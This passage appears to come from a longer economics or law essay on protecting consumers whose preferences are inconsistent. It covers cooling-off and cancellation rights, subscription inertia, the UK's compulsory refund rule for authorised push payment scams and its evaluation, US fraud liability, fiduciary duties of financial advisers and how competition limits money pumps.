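A buyer who knows about the right to cancel may still be reluctant to use it. In the laboratory study *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection* (2014), Sven Hoeppner examined surprise, the wish to return a favour and the wish to be consistent in doorstep selling. Surprise wears off in a few days, but a buyer may continue to feel that she ought to stand by her agreement. If so, the waiting period removes one pressure and leaves another. Her desire to look consistent would then stop her from correcting a mistake, which would be an odd result for the theory of coherence.

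Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, in *Selling Subscriptions* (2025), used card data on ten popular subscription services to study what happened when a customer's card was replaced and she had to provide new details or let the subscription lapse. Cancellations rose sharply in those months. Replacing a card doesn't change how much a customer values a service, so many customers had probably been paying without deciding to, although a few may have lost a subscription they wanted. The researchers estimate that customers' inertia raised sellers' revenue by 14% to more than 200%, depending on the service, compared with a market in which customers made an active choice every month.

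The British government seems to expect its own reforms to recover only part of such losses. Its *Government response to consultation on the implementation of the new subscription contracts*, updated in April 2026, estimates that people in the UK have 9.7 million unwanted subscriptions and spend £1.6 billion a year on them. About 3.6 million of these began as free or discounted trials. The government estimates that all the new measures together will benefit consumers by £400 million a year, equal to a quarter of the spending on unwanted subscriptions. The comparison is rough, because some of the benefit may take other forms, but it suggests that officials expect many people to keep paying despite the reminders.

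Legislators can reduce the attention and effort that cancelling requires of buyers. A reminder near the deadline helps someone who forgets, a cancel button helps someone who finds the process tedious, and an AI assistant that cancels add-ons in time could help with both. If a trial ends unless the buyer chooses to continue, she doesn't have to notice anything.

### Buyers who use the goods and send them back

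Cancellation rights also have costs. In *The Right to Withdraw in Contract Law* (2011), Omri Ben-Shahar and Eric Posner mainly weigh these costs against the value of what buyers learn by trying the goods. Someone who orders a jacket online can't tell whether it suits her until she has tried it on, but the jacket may then be worth less to the shop. The right to withdraw is worthwhile when the buyer gains more from what she learns than the goods lose in value.

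Suppose a jacket costs the shop €80 and turns out to be useless to one buyer in four. If that buyer has to keep it, the €80 is wasted. If she sends it back and the shop can resell it for €10 less, the return saves €70 and is worthwhile as long as postage and inspection cost less than that. But suppose Ivan buys a camera, uses it at a wedding and returns it on Monday for a full refund. Using the camera was worth €30 to him, but it lost €100 of its value, and the shop bears that loss.

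Ivan would not wear the jacket to a wedding and then return it if he had to pay for the lost value. European law comes close to this by making buyers pay for any loss in value caused by handling the goods more than is needed to check them. Ivan could try on the jacket for free, but he would owe the shop for any value it lost at the wedding. When Farah returns a barely used air conditioner, most of her loss disappears, whereas a full refund for Ivan moves the loss he created to the shop, which will probably recover it from other customers through higher prices.

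Services are harder to return than goods because customers cannot give back what they have already used. Under the UK rules, someone who cancels a service that has already begun gets a refund in proportion to the time remaining. Suppose a gym charges £365 a year, or £10 for a single visit. A customer who goes every day for ten days and then cancels pays £10 for visits that would have cost £100 if bought singly. During the consultation, businesses objected and proposed charging for what a customer had used, but the government kept the proportionate refund, partly to match its existing rules. Heritage charities feared that people would join, visit several properties in a fortnight and ask for their money back, and the government exempted these charities.

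Streaming companies had a similar worry, which they called "binge and cancel". They can ask a new customer to give up the initial cooling-off right in exchange for immediate access. They will not be able to ask for this when a trial turns into a paid contract, because the *Government response to consultation on the implementation of the new subscription contracts* found no substantial risk of bingeing at that point.

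Ben-Shahar and Posner would generally make the right to withdraw a default that buyers and sellers could agree to drop. People who never return anything could then get a lower price instead of paying for those who do. This works well if buyers know how likely they are to change their minds. But on the hot day, Farah thinks the machine is worth $600 and doubts she will want to cancel, so she would happily give up the right for a $10 discount. Three days later she thinks the machine is worth only $200, which is $300 less than the price, so the right would have been worth $300 to her. The FTC's rule forbids sellers to put such a waiver in the contract. Such misjudgments make a mandatory right easier to defend for doorstep sales, where the salesman can choose his moment, than for online shops, where people can take their time ordering a jacket.

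### Which inconsistencies a delay can repair

Time alone can correct Farah's inconsistency because it comes from a temporary state, but Ann's preferences are the same every day. Suppose Ann can cancel any of the three £1 swaps that brought her back to A. If she considers each swap separately, she won't cancel it, because she still thinks it was worth more than £1. She has to consider all three together to see that cancelling them would leave her with A and £3 more. A cooling-off period gives her time to work this out, but if she is able to, she might not have needed the law.

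Ben's tendency to delay is permanent, but a deadline can help him. Under the new UK rules, he would have 14 days after his first £10 charge to cancel and recover about £5. On the last day, the tedium of ringing the company would still feel like losing £12, or £7 after the refund. Putting it off for a month would still feel like losing £11, so he finally rings. Being able to cancel online would help him more. If the effort of cancelling felt like losing only 50p, he would do it before the first charge and pay nothing.

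A right to cancel can even harm someone who misjudges his own behaviour. Hugo is considering a £100 language course that he has an even chance of enjoying. It is worth £160 to him if he enjoys it and nothing if he doesn't. Without a right to cancel, he would lose £20 on average by buying it, so he would not. With a full refund available, he signs up because he expects to cancel if he dislikes the course, which would give him an average gain of £30. But Hugo tends to procrastinate, and if he cancels only 20% of the courses he dislikes, he loses £10 on average. The right leaves him no worse off only if he cancels at least 40% of them.

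*Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, 2023) reports an experiment with about two million readers of a European newspaper. Some were offered a trial that would renew automatically unless they cancelled, and others were offered one that would end unless they chose to continue. Between 24% and 36% fewer readers accepted the trial that renewed automatically. Readers who were sure they would cancel in time would have had little reason to care which trial they were offered, so many apparently foresaw that they might fail to. They protected themselves by declining, but missed a cheap trial that some of them would have enjoyed.

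## Fraud law and compulsory refunds

A right to cancel only helps if the seller is still there to return the money, so it does not protect people from someone who sets up a fake online shop and disappears with their payments. The law deals with fraud in two other ways. Police, courts and banks can punish or obstruct fraudsters so that fewer people lose money, or the law can make another party, usually a bank, refund the victim. A refund from a bank moves the loss to the bank rather than preventing it, but when the UK made such refunds compulsory in October 2024, banks responded by getting better at stopping fraud.

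### What a fraudster exploits

Kate gets a call from a man who says he works for her bank. He tells her that criminals have broken into her account and that she must move her £4,000 of savings to a safe account at once. She thinks he is probably telling the truth, so she moves the money, but he is lying and she loses it.

Like the buyer of the gilded watch, Kate lost money because of a false belief, and more coherent preferences would not have helped her. British regulators also define this crime, an authorised push payment (APP) scam, by the victim's mistake. A fraudster deceives a customer into sending money from her own account, either to someone she did not mean to pay or for a purpose she did not intend. Ann and Ben could not claim refunds as victims of an APP scam, because both knew whom they were paying and what for.

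Some frauds also exploit inconsistency. A caller who insists that Kate act at once is trying to stop her from reconsidering when she is calmer, as Farah did with her air conditioner. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), a consultancy's study for the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), describes victims of romance and investment scams who still refuse to believe their bank after hours of phone calls. But these scams also depend on a false belief, because victims would not send money if they knew the fiancé or the investment was fake. Fraud law is therefore weaker evidence about whether institutions replace coherence than about what people and banks do when the law moves a loss from one to the other.

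### Punishing fraudsters and getting in their way

Fraud is a business with costs and risks. A gang might spend £5,000 on a thousand phone calls and some bank accounts to receive the money. If one call in a hundred succeeds and brings in £2,000, the gang takes £20,000. It also has a 2% chance of going to prison, which its members would pay £500,000 to avoid, so the risk costs them £10,000. Their average gain is then £5,000. If the police double the chance of catching them, they can expect to lose £5,000 and will stop. The same happens if the banks freeze half of the payments before the gang can withdraw them.

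In the formula for coherence pressure, deterrence lowers n, the number of encounters, and freezing payments lowers q, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Both protect people who never learn that the gang existed. They may also make people less careful, but only because people face less risk of fraud.

Fraudsters are hard to deter when they are out of reach, and much of the money from APP scams goes overseas. In the first year of compulsory refunds, the victims' banks recovered only 16% of the value of refundable claims, according to Frontier Economics. Most of the refunds therefore lowered b, the victim's share of the loss, without taking back the fraudster's gain.

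Banks have had more success in blocking fraud. One bank's app now tells customers whether the bank is really on the phone to them. The bank reports that this notice, together with new rules for spotting suspicious payments, cut phone scams like Kate's by more than 70%. The notice would have corrected her mistaken belief during the call.

### The British refund rule

British banks used to decide for themselves whether to refund people like Kate. In 2016 the consumer group Which? formally complained to the PSR, and in 2019 most of the major banks signed a voluntary code. By 2023, firms that had signed it were refunding 68% of the money their customers lost to APP scams, while other firms were refunding 17%. The PSR's compulsory rule replaced the code on 7 October 2024. It covers individuals, very small businesses and small charities, and applies to Faster Payments, the system that carries most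 transfers between British banks. The Bank of England introduced similar protection for CHAPS, a system for large same-day payments.

Under the rule, Kate reports the scam to her own bank, which normally has five business days to refund her. The bank can pause that deadline to ask for more information, but it must decide by the 35th business day. The bank that received the money then reimburses Kate's bank for half of the refund. If Kate gets back her whole £4,000, each bank pays £2,000, not counting any money recovered from the fraudster.

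Her bank may deduct an excess of up to £100, and it doesn't have to refund more than £85,000 per claim. According to Ramsey's Which? article *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, the PSR had planned a limit of £415,000 but lowered it after parts of the banking industry raised concerns. More than 99% of refundable claims are below the £85,000 limit.

Because of the excess and the limit, victims bear very different shares of their losses. If a bank deducts the full £100, someone who pays £150 for trainers that never arrive bears two-thirds of the loss, while Kate bears 2.5%. Someone who loses £200,000 may bear £115,000 or more, over half of the loss.

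Customers must also meet a "standard of caution", which consists of four duties:

- to take account of clear warnings that a payment is probably a scam
- to report the scam promptly, and within 13 months of the last payment
- to answer the bank's reasonable requests for information
- to let the bank report the scam to the police, or do so themselves if asked

A bank can refuse a refund only if the customer failed in one of these duties through gross negligence, which means much more than ordinary carelessness. It can't apply the standard of caution or the excess to a customer whose vulnerability materially affected her ability to protect herself. Only the duty about warnings concerns what a customer does before she pays.

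The rule doesn't cover international transfers, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or, in most cases, transfers between a customer's own accounts. It also excludes "civil disputes", in which a genuine seller delivers something late or of poor quality. This exclusion is hard to apply because a builder who takes a deposit and does a terrible job may have been dishonest or just incompetent. For every £100 of confirmed scam losses, firms reject another £16 of claims as civil disputes.

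### Did fraud fall?

Frontier Economics published its evaluation in July 2026. The rule applied to every firm at the same time, so Frontier had no unaffected firms to compare them with. Instead, it set out the steps by which the rule was supposed to reduce fraud and looked for evidence of each. It obtained data from 23 firms that together handle about 95% of Faster Payments, and interviewed firms, consumer groups and others involved in preventing fraud.

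The main estimate compares scams from April to December 2023 with scams in the first year of the rule. It leaves out the first nine months of 2024, when firms were already preparing, and adjusts for the summer peak in fraud. Because victims often take months to notice a scam, it counts only those reported within six months. The monthly value of these scams was about 21% lower under the rule than in 2023, which comes to £73 million a year.

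The rule's effect may have been larger or smaller than this estimate. Without the rule, fraud might have grown as online payments increased and fraudsters began to use AI, or fallen as banks improved their defences for other reasons. The estimate is also a poor guide to investment scams, which victims take especially long to report. One company that helps victims claim refunds found an average delay of 18 months. If that is typical, many victims will miss the rule's 13-month deadline.

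Other figures seem to show fraud rising. The trade association UK Finance recorded £316 million of APP losses in the first half of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Losses from payments that customers had not authorised, such as purchases with stolen cards, fell by 2% to £343.5 million. UK Finance counts a scam when a firm closes the claim, which may be long after the payment, and its figures include losses by businesses and losses on international transfers.

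Frontier Economics uses this delay to reconcile its results with an earlier rise in UK Finance's figures for 2025. But the delay is a weaker explanation for 2026, since by then more of the claims must concern payments made under the rule. Frontier's data also show a rise when scams are sorted by the date of the claim. Excluding investment scams, their value was 20% higher in the second half of 2025 than two years earlier, though Frontier had to assume the figures for the last three months. More victims may also have been claiming, but Frontier found no conclusive evidence of this. It seems likely that fraud fell in the rule's first year, but it is too early to say that it has stayed down.

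### Who gained and who paid

Firms refunded 54% of the money lost to APP scams before the rule and 65% after it. The PSR (2026) reports a higher figure, 88%, on its online dashboard because it excludes claims the rule doesn't cover.

The evaluation reports £73 million a year for two different things. One is the fall in the value of scams. The other is the benefit to consumers, made up of £34 million in unrefunded losses they avoided because there were fewer scams, and £39 million from firms refunding a larger share of the remaining losses. The two totals overlap, so adding them would count some of the money twice. The consumer benefit may also be slightly too high, because the evaluation applies the higher refund rate to the 2023 level of fraud and so includes about £8 million in extra refunds for scams that never took place.

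Under their old policies, firms would have refunded the other £39 million of the fall in scams, so preventing those scams saved them money. But they refunded a larger share of the remaining scams, so their total refunds stayed about the same. They also spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million more each year on preventing fraud, handling claims and complying with the rule. Subtracting this from the £73 million fall in scams leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year.

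That benefit could disappear if fraudsters moved to payments the rule doesn't cover, such as international ones. Consumers' losses from international APP scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused the whole increase, and if scams that victims are slow to report fell as much as the others, the result would be between a net cost of £4 million and a net benefit of £8 million. The consultants think the true result is probably positive, because fraud would otherwise have grown.

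### Why the firms acted

Suppose a bank's customers include criminals who receive £10 million a year from scams. Before the rule, the bank would generally have borne none of this loss, so a monitoring system that stopped half of the payments would have saved victims and other banks £5 million but saved this bank nothing. If all the losses are now refundable, the bank has to pay half of them, or £5 million a year. The system would save the bank £2.5 million a year, so it is worth buying for £2 million.

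Firms strengthened their controls by monitoring payments more closely, looking for accounts that criminals were using and hiring staff to talk to customers who seemed to be in the middle of a scam. One firm that had not signed the old code told Frontier Economics that the rule was "the main driver behind the investment". Its chief executive led a review, and the firm introduced new machine-learning models and began holding risky payments. Its losses were about half what it had forecast. Firms that already refunded most of their customers were more likely to say that the rule had sped up existing plans.

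The five firms that had received scam money at the highest rate for their size cut that rate by between 52% and 94%. Among the five with the lowest rates, the largest cut was 23%, and some made no cut. Part of this difference may be chance, since a firm with an unusually bad year often does better afterwards, and some firms with weak controls would probably have improved them anyway. But together with the reasons the firms gave, the difference is good evidence that the rule contributed.

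So the loss moved to payment firms, which then prevented some of it. This worked because a bank can do things its customers can't. Kate can't see that six other people have sent their savings to the same new account this morning, but the bank that holds the account can. The firms changed what happened when a customer with a false belief tried to make a payment, and they did not have to make anyone's preferences more coherent to do it.

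Under the equal split, the bank in the example would not pay £3 million for its monitoring system, because it would keep only £2.5 million of the £5 million saving. The victims' banks have a reason to prevent the other half of the loss, but they don't control how carefully another bank checks its customers. Online platforms have even less reason to act, since the rule makes them pay nothing. About 69% of APP scams start on these platforms, accounting for 30% of the money lost. Scams that start with a call or text account for another 31%. UK Finance wants the government to impose stronger duties on technology and telecoms companies.

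### Did customers become less careful?

Before the rule, some banks warned that customers would stop taking care if they knew they would get their money back. The PSR says there is no evidence of "reckless consumer behaviour". The consultants also found no evidence that changes in consumers' behaviour had affected the amount of reported fraud. This is weaker than finding that behaviour did not change, and most of their measures could easily have missed a change.

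One measure is how often firms refuse a refund because the customer was not cautious enough. The PSR's dashboard, updated in July 2026, shows that firms refused about 1,700 claims for this reason in the first quarter of the year, or 2% of claims, compared with 3% over the rule's first 18 months. The PSR takes the low figure as a sign that people have not become much less careful. But firms kept no such records before the rule, so nobody can say whether the share has changed since then. Refusal rates also vary widely between firms. Most large firms refuse hardly anyone on this ground, and some say the test of gross negligence is almost impossible to meet, while one firm refused 28% of claims by value. The most common reason for refusal was that the customer had not answered requests for information, which does not show how careful she was before she paid.

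Frontier Economics also looked at customers who claimed more than once. Their share of claims was rising before the rule and did not rise faster afterwards. This is a better test because it compares the periods before and after, but the data miss anyone who claimed from two different firms.

In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew about the refund rule, and the rest couldn't have responded to it. If those who knew had previously lost as much as other people and then became 20% more likely to fall for a scam, total losses would rise by less than 5%, which the firms' new controls could easily offset. Low awareness therefore helps to explain why the rule had little effect on people's caution in its first year, but it also makes that year a poor guide to what would happen if everyone knew about the rule.

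People may also expect a refund without knowing about the rule. In the same survey, 53% of victims who had received a refund were confident they would get their money back if they were defrauded in future, compared with 30% of victims who had not received one and 25% of people who had never been victims. But the survey doesn't show that the confident people took less care.

Even a fully informed public would have had only a modest reason to become less careful. On average, victims bore 46% of their losses before the rule and 35% after it. This drop would matter mainly to people for whom taking care was barely worthwhile. If Maya had borne 46% of her expected £80 a year in losses, her share would have been £36.80, enough to justify spending £30 worth of time on reading. At 35%, her share would have been £28, and she would have stopped. Someone who needed only £10 worth of time to check would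 have carried on. Refunds also don't remove the shame and distress of being a victim, and 85% of victims in the survey reported long-term effects, so people still have a strong reason to avoid scams.

Some payment firms disagree with the official view. One told the consultants that people no longer check a stranger selling expensive trainers on Facebook Marketplace, because they know the bank will pay. Several firms thought that carelessness would show up first in small purchases like this, and the number of payments in purchase scams has risen by more than 10% since the rule began. But fraudsters have also been splitting large payments into several small ones to avoid setting off the banks' alarms, which may explain some of the rise. Buyers also often still lose some money, because former members of the code deduct an excess from the refund in 53% of cases and other firms do so in 93%.

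Any loss of caution was probably too small to cancel out the effect of the firms' controls in the first year. The rule may soon change. Regulation Tomorrow's *payment fraud falls by 73m following psr reimbursement scheme* (2026) reports that the PSR planned a formal consultation for December 2026. In its *APP scams policy roadmap*, the PSR promises to consider clearer guidance on the standard of caution and a review of the 13-month deadline, with a decision due in May 2027.

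### Who pressed the button in American law

American federal law protects bank customers well when someone else takes money from their account, but poorly when a fraudster persuades them to send it. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, a customer who loses a bank card and reports it within two business days of finding out is liable for no more than $50 of unauthorised transfers. If she takes longer, she may owe up to $500, and if she doesn't report a theft within 60 days of the bank statement that shows it, she can lose everything the thief takes after that. Her bank can't raise these limits for carelessness, even if she wrote her PIN on the card.

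These limits apply only to transfers that the customer did not authorise. If Kate lived in Ohio and the caller tricked her into reading out a security code, then used it to move $4,000, she would lose at most $50, provided she reported it promptly. If he persuaded her to make the transfer herself, federal law would generally not oblige her bank to refund anything. Some American banks voluntarily refund victims of certain impostor scams, much as British banks did under the old code.

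In both cases, Kate mistakes a criminal for an employee of her bank, but a different party bears the loss and so has a reason to prevent the next one. When the caller uses her code, her bank pays $3,950 and can save money by recognising an unfamiliar device. When she makes the transfer herself, she pays the full $4,000, and the bank that opened the caller's account may lose nothing. Americans reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, according to the FTC, and they lost more through bank transfers and cryptocurrency than through all other payment methods combined.

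## Fiduciary duties

Kate had to judge for herself whether to believe the caller, and Farah had to decide whether to keep the air conditioner. People often hand harder choices to somebody else, such as a lawyer, a trustee or a financial adviser. The helper soon learns what the client misunderstands and can profit from it. In many such relationships the law therefore imposes a fiduciary duty, an obligation to act for the client's benefit. Its two main parts are a duty of loyalty, which forbids the helper to put his own interests ahead of the client's, and a duty of care, which requires him to be as diligent and skilful as a competent person in his position would be.

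Fraud law requires much less than fiduciary duties do. A broker who truthfully tells a client that a fund charges 1.7% a year has not deceived her, even if he knows of an almost identical fund that charges 0.2%. But a duty of loyalty would forbid him from recommending the more expensive fund in order to earn more, and a duty of care would require him to look for the cheaper one. Facciolo (2015), a law article on financial advice, quotes the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, who held trustees to "something stricter than the morals of the market place" and said that honesty alone was not enough.

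A fiduciary duty can therefore protect people with incoherent preferences from exploitation that involves no deception, which fraud law can't. Some brokers who earn a commission on every trade keep persuading a client to swap one investment for another, which is called churning. A loyal adviser could not charge Ann £3 to take her from A back to A.

### Removing the adviser's gain

Suppose Lena has $100,000 to invest for ten years and is attracted to a fund that did very well last year. It charges 1.7% a year, while a fund that tracks the whole stock market charges 0.2%. Both will earn the same return before charges. If her balance stayed at $100,000, she would pay $17,000 in charges over the ten years for the first fund and $2,000 for the tracker.

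Lena's broker earns a $6,000 commission from the more expensive fund's manager if she buys that fund, and nothing if she buys the tracker fund. He praises last year's returns, and every figure he gives her is correct. A loyal adviser would charge her a flat $1,500 and recommend the tracker.

| | Conflicted sale | Loyal recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Fund charges over ten years | $17,000 | $2,000 |
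| Lena's fee to the adviser | $0 | $1,500 |
| Total cost to Lena | $17,000 | $3,500 |
| Adviser's income | $6,000 | $1,500 |

In both cases, Lena mistakenly expects last year's winner to win again. The loyal adviser saves her $13,500 because he has nothing to gain from agreeing with her.

The law can make the broker behave like the loyal adviser by letting Lena sue him for the $15,000 in extra charges. The conflicted sale earns him $4,500 more than honest advice would, so the threat of a suit deters him if he thinks the chance of having to pay is above 30%. If it does, the $15,000 stays in Lena's account. If it doesn't and she wins her case, he bears some of the loss, because he pays her $15,000 but received only $6,000 of the charges. The fund's manager keeps the other $9,000.

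### Who owes the duty in the United States

American financial advisers' duties depend on how they are registered. Investment advisers, who sell advice, owe their clients a fiduciary duty under federal law. For a long time, brokers, who carry out trades, only had to recommend products that suited the customer. Since June 2020, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule called Regulation Best Interest has required brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment, without putting their own interests first. They can still earn commissions, and they generally don't have to monitor the customer's account.

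The Department of Labor, which oversees workplace pensions, has twice tried to extend a fiduciary duty to more of the people who advise on retirement savings. A federal appeals court struck down its 2016 rule in 2018, and two courts in Texas blocked a 2024 version before it took effect. A 1975 test therefore remained in force, which generally makes someone a fiduciary only if he advises the saver regularly. A salesman who persuades a retiring worker to move her savings into an annuity and never speaks to her again is usually not a fiduciary under this test.

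### Better annuities and fewer firms

Courts in some states impose a fiduciary duty on brokers through common law, which is law made by judges' decisions. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) uses the differences between states to estimate the duty's effects on individual sales of deferred annuities, contracts in which a saver pays an insurer now in return for money later, often as retirement income. Comparing fiduciaries with other advisers could be misleading, because scrupulous advisers may choose to become fiduciaries. Comparing states avoids this problem because advisers have no say in their state's past court decisions.

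The duty raised the annuities' risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points. If Lena's $100,000 grew at 3.25% a year instead of 3%, she would have about $3,300 more after ten years. The duty also reduced the entry of affected firms by 16%.

The duty could lead to better products and fewer firms in two ways. It might raise a firm's fixed costs, for example by adding $50,000 a year for lawyers and insurance whatever the firm sells. Firms that could barely cover their costs would stay out of the market. If those firms would have sold the worst annuities, average quality would rise even if the remaining advisers didn't change their recommendations. Or the duty might raise the cost of giving bad advice, since each bad sale could lead to a lawsuit. Advisers would then recommend better annuities, and firms that relied on selling bad ones would stay away.

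If only fixed costs mattered, a stricter duty could keep driving firms out of the market without improving anyone's advice. Bhattacharya and colleagues modeled how firms decide whether to enter the market and what to recommend, and found that both kinds of cost had risen. In their simulations, advice improved with each increase in the duty's strictness. These results depend on the model's accuracy, and the simulated duties were stricter than any the states had imposed. Fewer people might also find an adviser, even if those who do receive better advice.

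### Testing advisers with mistaken clients

Sales records don't show what a client believed before the meeting. To control this, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent advisers trained visitors whose portfolios reflected either a particular mistake or a sensible strategy. Some visitors chased returns, buying whatever had recently gone up, as Lena wanted to. Advisers could profit from this mistake by selling them actively managed funds, whose managers pick investments and charge higher fees. Others held a lot of their own employer's shares, which is risky but earns an adviser nothing. A third group had sensible portfolios of low-fee index funds, which track the market and also earn an adviser little.

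The advisers failed to correct their visitors' mistakes and often reinforced those that were profitable for the advisers. They recommended actively managed funds even to people who already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio, so a client could leave with a worse plan than she came with. Schoar (2015) reports in *Middle Class Economics Forum*, a statement published by Democrats in Congress, that the visitors made more than 250 visits in and around Boston, posing as savers in their thirties or early fifties. Advisers encouraged index funds in 7.5% of the sessions and strongly pushed actively managed funds in 50%.

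Advisers with a fiduciary duty were less likely than brokers to move people out of index funds or to confirm their mistaken beliefs, although Schoar's statement doesn't include the size of the difference. Some of the difference may be due to the kind of person who becomes a fiduciary adviser. The annuity study is stronger evidence that the duty itself improves advice, but the audit shows more clearly what bad advice consists of. The audit visits took place before Regulation Best Interest, so brokers may behave differently now.

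Telling clients about the conflict seems to help less than removing it. Germany made advisers explain at the start of a session how they were paid, and Schoar says this had no noticeable effect, because an adviser can easily overwhelm the client with information. Even if Lena knew about the $6,000 commission, she would still have to work out which of the broker's opinions to ignore.

### Advisers who offend again

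A fiduciary duty deters only advisers who expect to face consequences for breaching it. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and about a third of these had more than one offence. The study covers about 1.2 million people who were advisers between 2005 and 2015. It counts as misconduct only events that suggest wrongdoing, such as regulatory and criminal offences and disputes settled in the customer's favour. Past offenders were five times as likely to offend as the average adviser, even compared with colleagues in the same firm and place at the same time.

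Employers do punish misconduct. Almost half of the advisers who committed it had left their jobs by the following year, compared with 19% of other advisers. But according to Egan and colleagues, 44% of those who lost their jobs found another job in the industry within a year, usually at a firm that paid less and employed more people with misconduct records. These records are public, so a client could avoid many repeat offenders by looking them up. Some clients presumably don't know the records exist, and misconduct was more common at firms that served ordinary savers and in counties with older and less educated populations.

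This pattern also appeared among investment advisers, even though they were subject to a fiduciary duty throughout. Egan and colleagues suggest that extending the duty to everyone might improve investments but not deal adequately with misconduct. The comparison with brokers is blurred because about 84% of active investment advisers were also registered as brokers. Records of misconduct also exclude whatever clients never notice. Lena would probably not complain about $1,500 a year in unnecessary charges, because she would see only a fund growing a little more slowly than it might have. The median settlement was $40,000, which suggests that clients mostly pursue much larger losses than hers.

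### Advisers who share their clients' errors

In all these cases the adviser might know better than his client and give bad advice for money, or he might believe his own advice. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) found that Canadian advisers typically invested their own money the same way as their clients' money, trading often, chasing returns, choosing expensive funds and diversifying too little.

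The study covers 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients of two firms between 1999 and 2013. The funds in the advisers' own accounts charged an average of 2.43% a year, and those in their clients' accounts charged 2.36%. After allowing for risk, both groups earned about 3% a year less than they would have by tracking the market. On the average client's account of C$55,300, that is roughly C$1,700 a year.

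If the advisers had known their recommendations were poor, they would probably have bought something else for themselves. Estate agents seem to treat their own sales differently from their clients'. Linnainmaa and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents left their own homes on the market longer than their clients' homes and got higher prices. The advisers do not seem to have bought expensive funds just to convince their clients, because clients could not see an adviser's account unless he showed it to them, and advisers kept the same habits after they left the industry. The average adviser would have made more money by copying his clients.

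The advisers' beliefs influenced how their clients invested. When an adviser died or retired and his clients had to move to another, their investments changed in ways that confirmed this. Clients of the worst tenth of advisers, ranked by the returns on the advisers' own investments, earned 1.6 percentage points a year less than clients of the best tenth. The correlations between advisers' habits and their clients' habits were only 0.14 to 0.29, so clients' own tastes also played a part.

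Loyalty can't correct a mistake that the adviser shares. If Lena's broker also expects last year's winner to win again, he will recommend the same fund with or without the commission, and will probably put his own savings in it. Advisers who did this bore the whole loss on their own accounts, so their bearing share in the formula for coherence pressure was 1, but many still didn't change. They may not have noticed the loss, because a fund that returns 5% when the market returns 8% still looks like a success. A buying agent that compares products in a biased way would present the same problem, even if the law required it to be loyal.

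The Canadian advisers had no fiduciary duty, only a weaker obligation to deal fairly and recommend suitable investments. The study therefore doesn't measure what a fiduciary duty would have achieved. Linnainmaa and colleagues also don't rule out conflicts of interest, and other advisers may knowingly sell bad products. A firm could also profit by hiring advisers who sincerely believe in expensive funds. This doesn't explain the advisers in the study, who ran their own franchises, but it would let a firm elsewhere benefit from bad advice even if each adviser was loyal to clients.

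The duty of care requires competence as well as good intentions, but courts usually judge competence by what other competent advisers do. If most of the profession believes in choosing expensive funds, an adviser who recommends one has met the usual standard. The duty would help Lena only if the court held advisers to the evidence on investment returns instead of to their colleagues' habits.

### What clients must say and courts must judge

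A loyal adviser also has to know what his client wants, which is difficult if her wants conflict. Whichever of A, B and C he recommends to Ann, she would pay more than £1 to have one of the others. He can keep her money safe by refusing to sell her the swaps and pointing out that she is going in a circle, but his duty of loyalty doesn't determine which of the three she should keep.

Clients who change their minds raise a similar problem. Suppose Lena tells her adviser in January that she wants to leave her savings alone for ten years. In March the market falls by 20%, and she tells him to sell everything. He could follow the latest instruction or try to hold her to her plan, and he could defend either as loyal. The Canadian advisers filled in a form recording each new client's tolerance for risk, financial knowledge, salary and wealth. Lena's adviser could consult such a form in March, but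 it can't show whether she has panicked or has learnt that she dislikes risk more than she thought.

If a client sues her adviser, a court must decide whether he served her well, and the result of an investment is a poor guide. Last year's winning fund might beat the tracker again by luck, and a sensible portfolio can lose a third of its value in a bad year. Schoar therefore argues that the law should judge whether advice was sound when the adviser gave it, and should not expose him to lawsuits merely because the market fell. The court then needs a record of what he knew and what alternatives he considered. It also needs some view of what sound advice would have been, which is hardest to form when experts disagree.

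Facciolo thinks the American debate wrongly concentrated on who should owe a fiduciary duty instead of on the particular practices that create conflicts of interest. Britain targeted one such practice when it banned commissions in 2013. A court can establish whether an adviser took a forbidden payment without knowing what the client wanted or how the investments should have performed. But Schoar worries that such bans favour advisers who belong to a single fund company over independent ones, and that companies will find other ways to pay for recommendations. She prefers a fiduciary standard because it leaves firms free to organise their advice as they choose.

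## Competition and seller reputations

Legislatures, regulators and courts created cancellation rights, compulsory refunds and fiduciary duties to protect people, but competition can protect them even when none of these bodies acts. If one trader profits from a customer's inconsistency, a rival can win the customer by offering the same deal for slightly less. Customers can also warn each other about bad sellers, and online marketplaces now collect and display these warnings.

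### Why rivals undercut a money pump

Suppose Nora has a ticket for a film on Friday. On Monday she would rather go to a concert on Saturday, and would pay up to £6 to change. But she gives extra weight to whatever she can enjoy immediately, so on Friday afternoon she would pay up to £4 to change back. A trader with no rivals charges her £5 on Monday and £3 on Friday. She ends up with her original ticket and £8 less.

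Now suppose that both tickets sell everywhere for £20 and that swapping them costs a trader nothing. A rival can offer Monday's swap for £4 and still make a profit, another can offer it for £3, and so on until the price reaches zero. Nora changes her mind twice, as before, but pays nothing. Her ticket is worth £20 at every step, so no series of swaps at market prices can leave her with the same ticket and less money. She could still lose if film tickets always cost more on Friday than on Monday, but other traders would then buy them on Monday to resell on Friday until the two prices were equal.

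Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove a much more general result. The consumers in their theorem trade over time in a competitive economy and may have any "time-separable" preferences, meaning that at each moment a consumer's satisfaction is the sum of the values she puts on what she will have in each period. She may revise those values later, as Nora does, and her beliefs about her own future behaviour may be completely wrong. In equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with (a Dutch book, or money pump).

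The theorem doesn't cover Ann, because someone whose satisfaction is a sum of values can't have cyclic preferences at a single moment. Competition would still help her, since rivals would undercut each other until the £1 charge for each swap fell to what the swap cost them. The theorem also holds only under real competition, so a monopolist could still exploit Nora.

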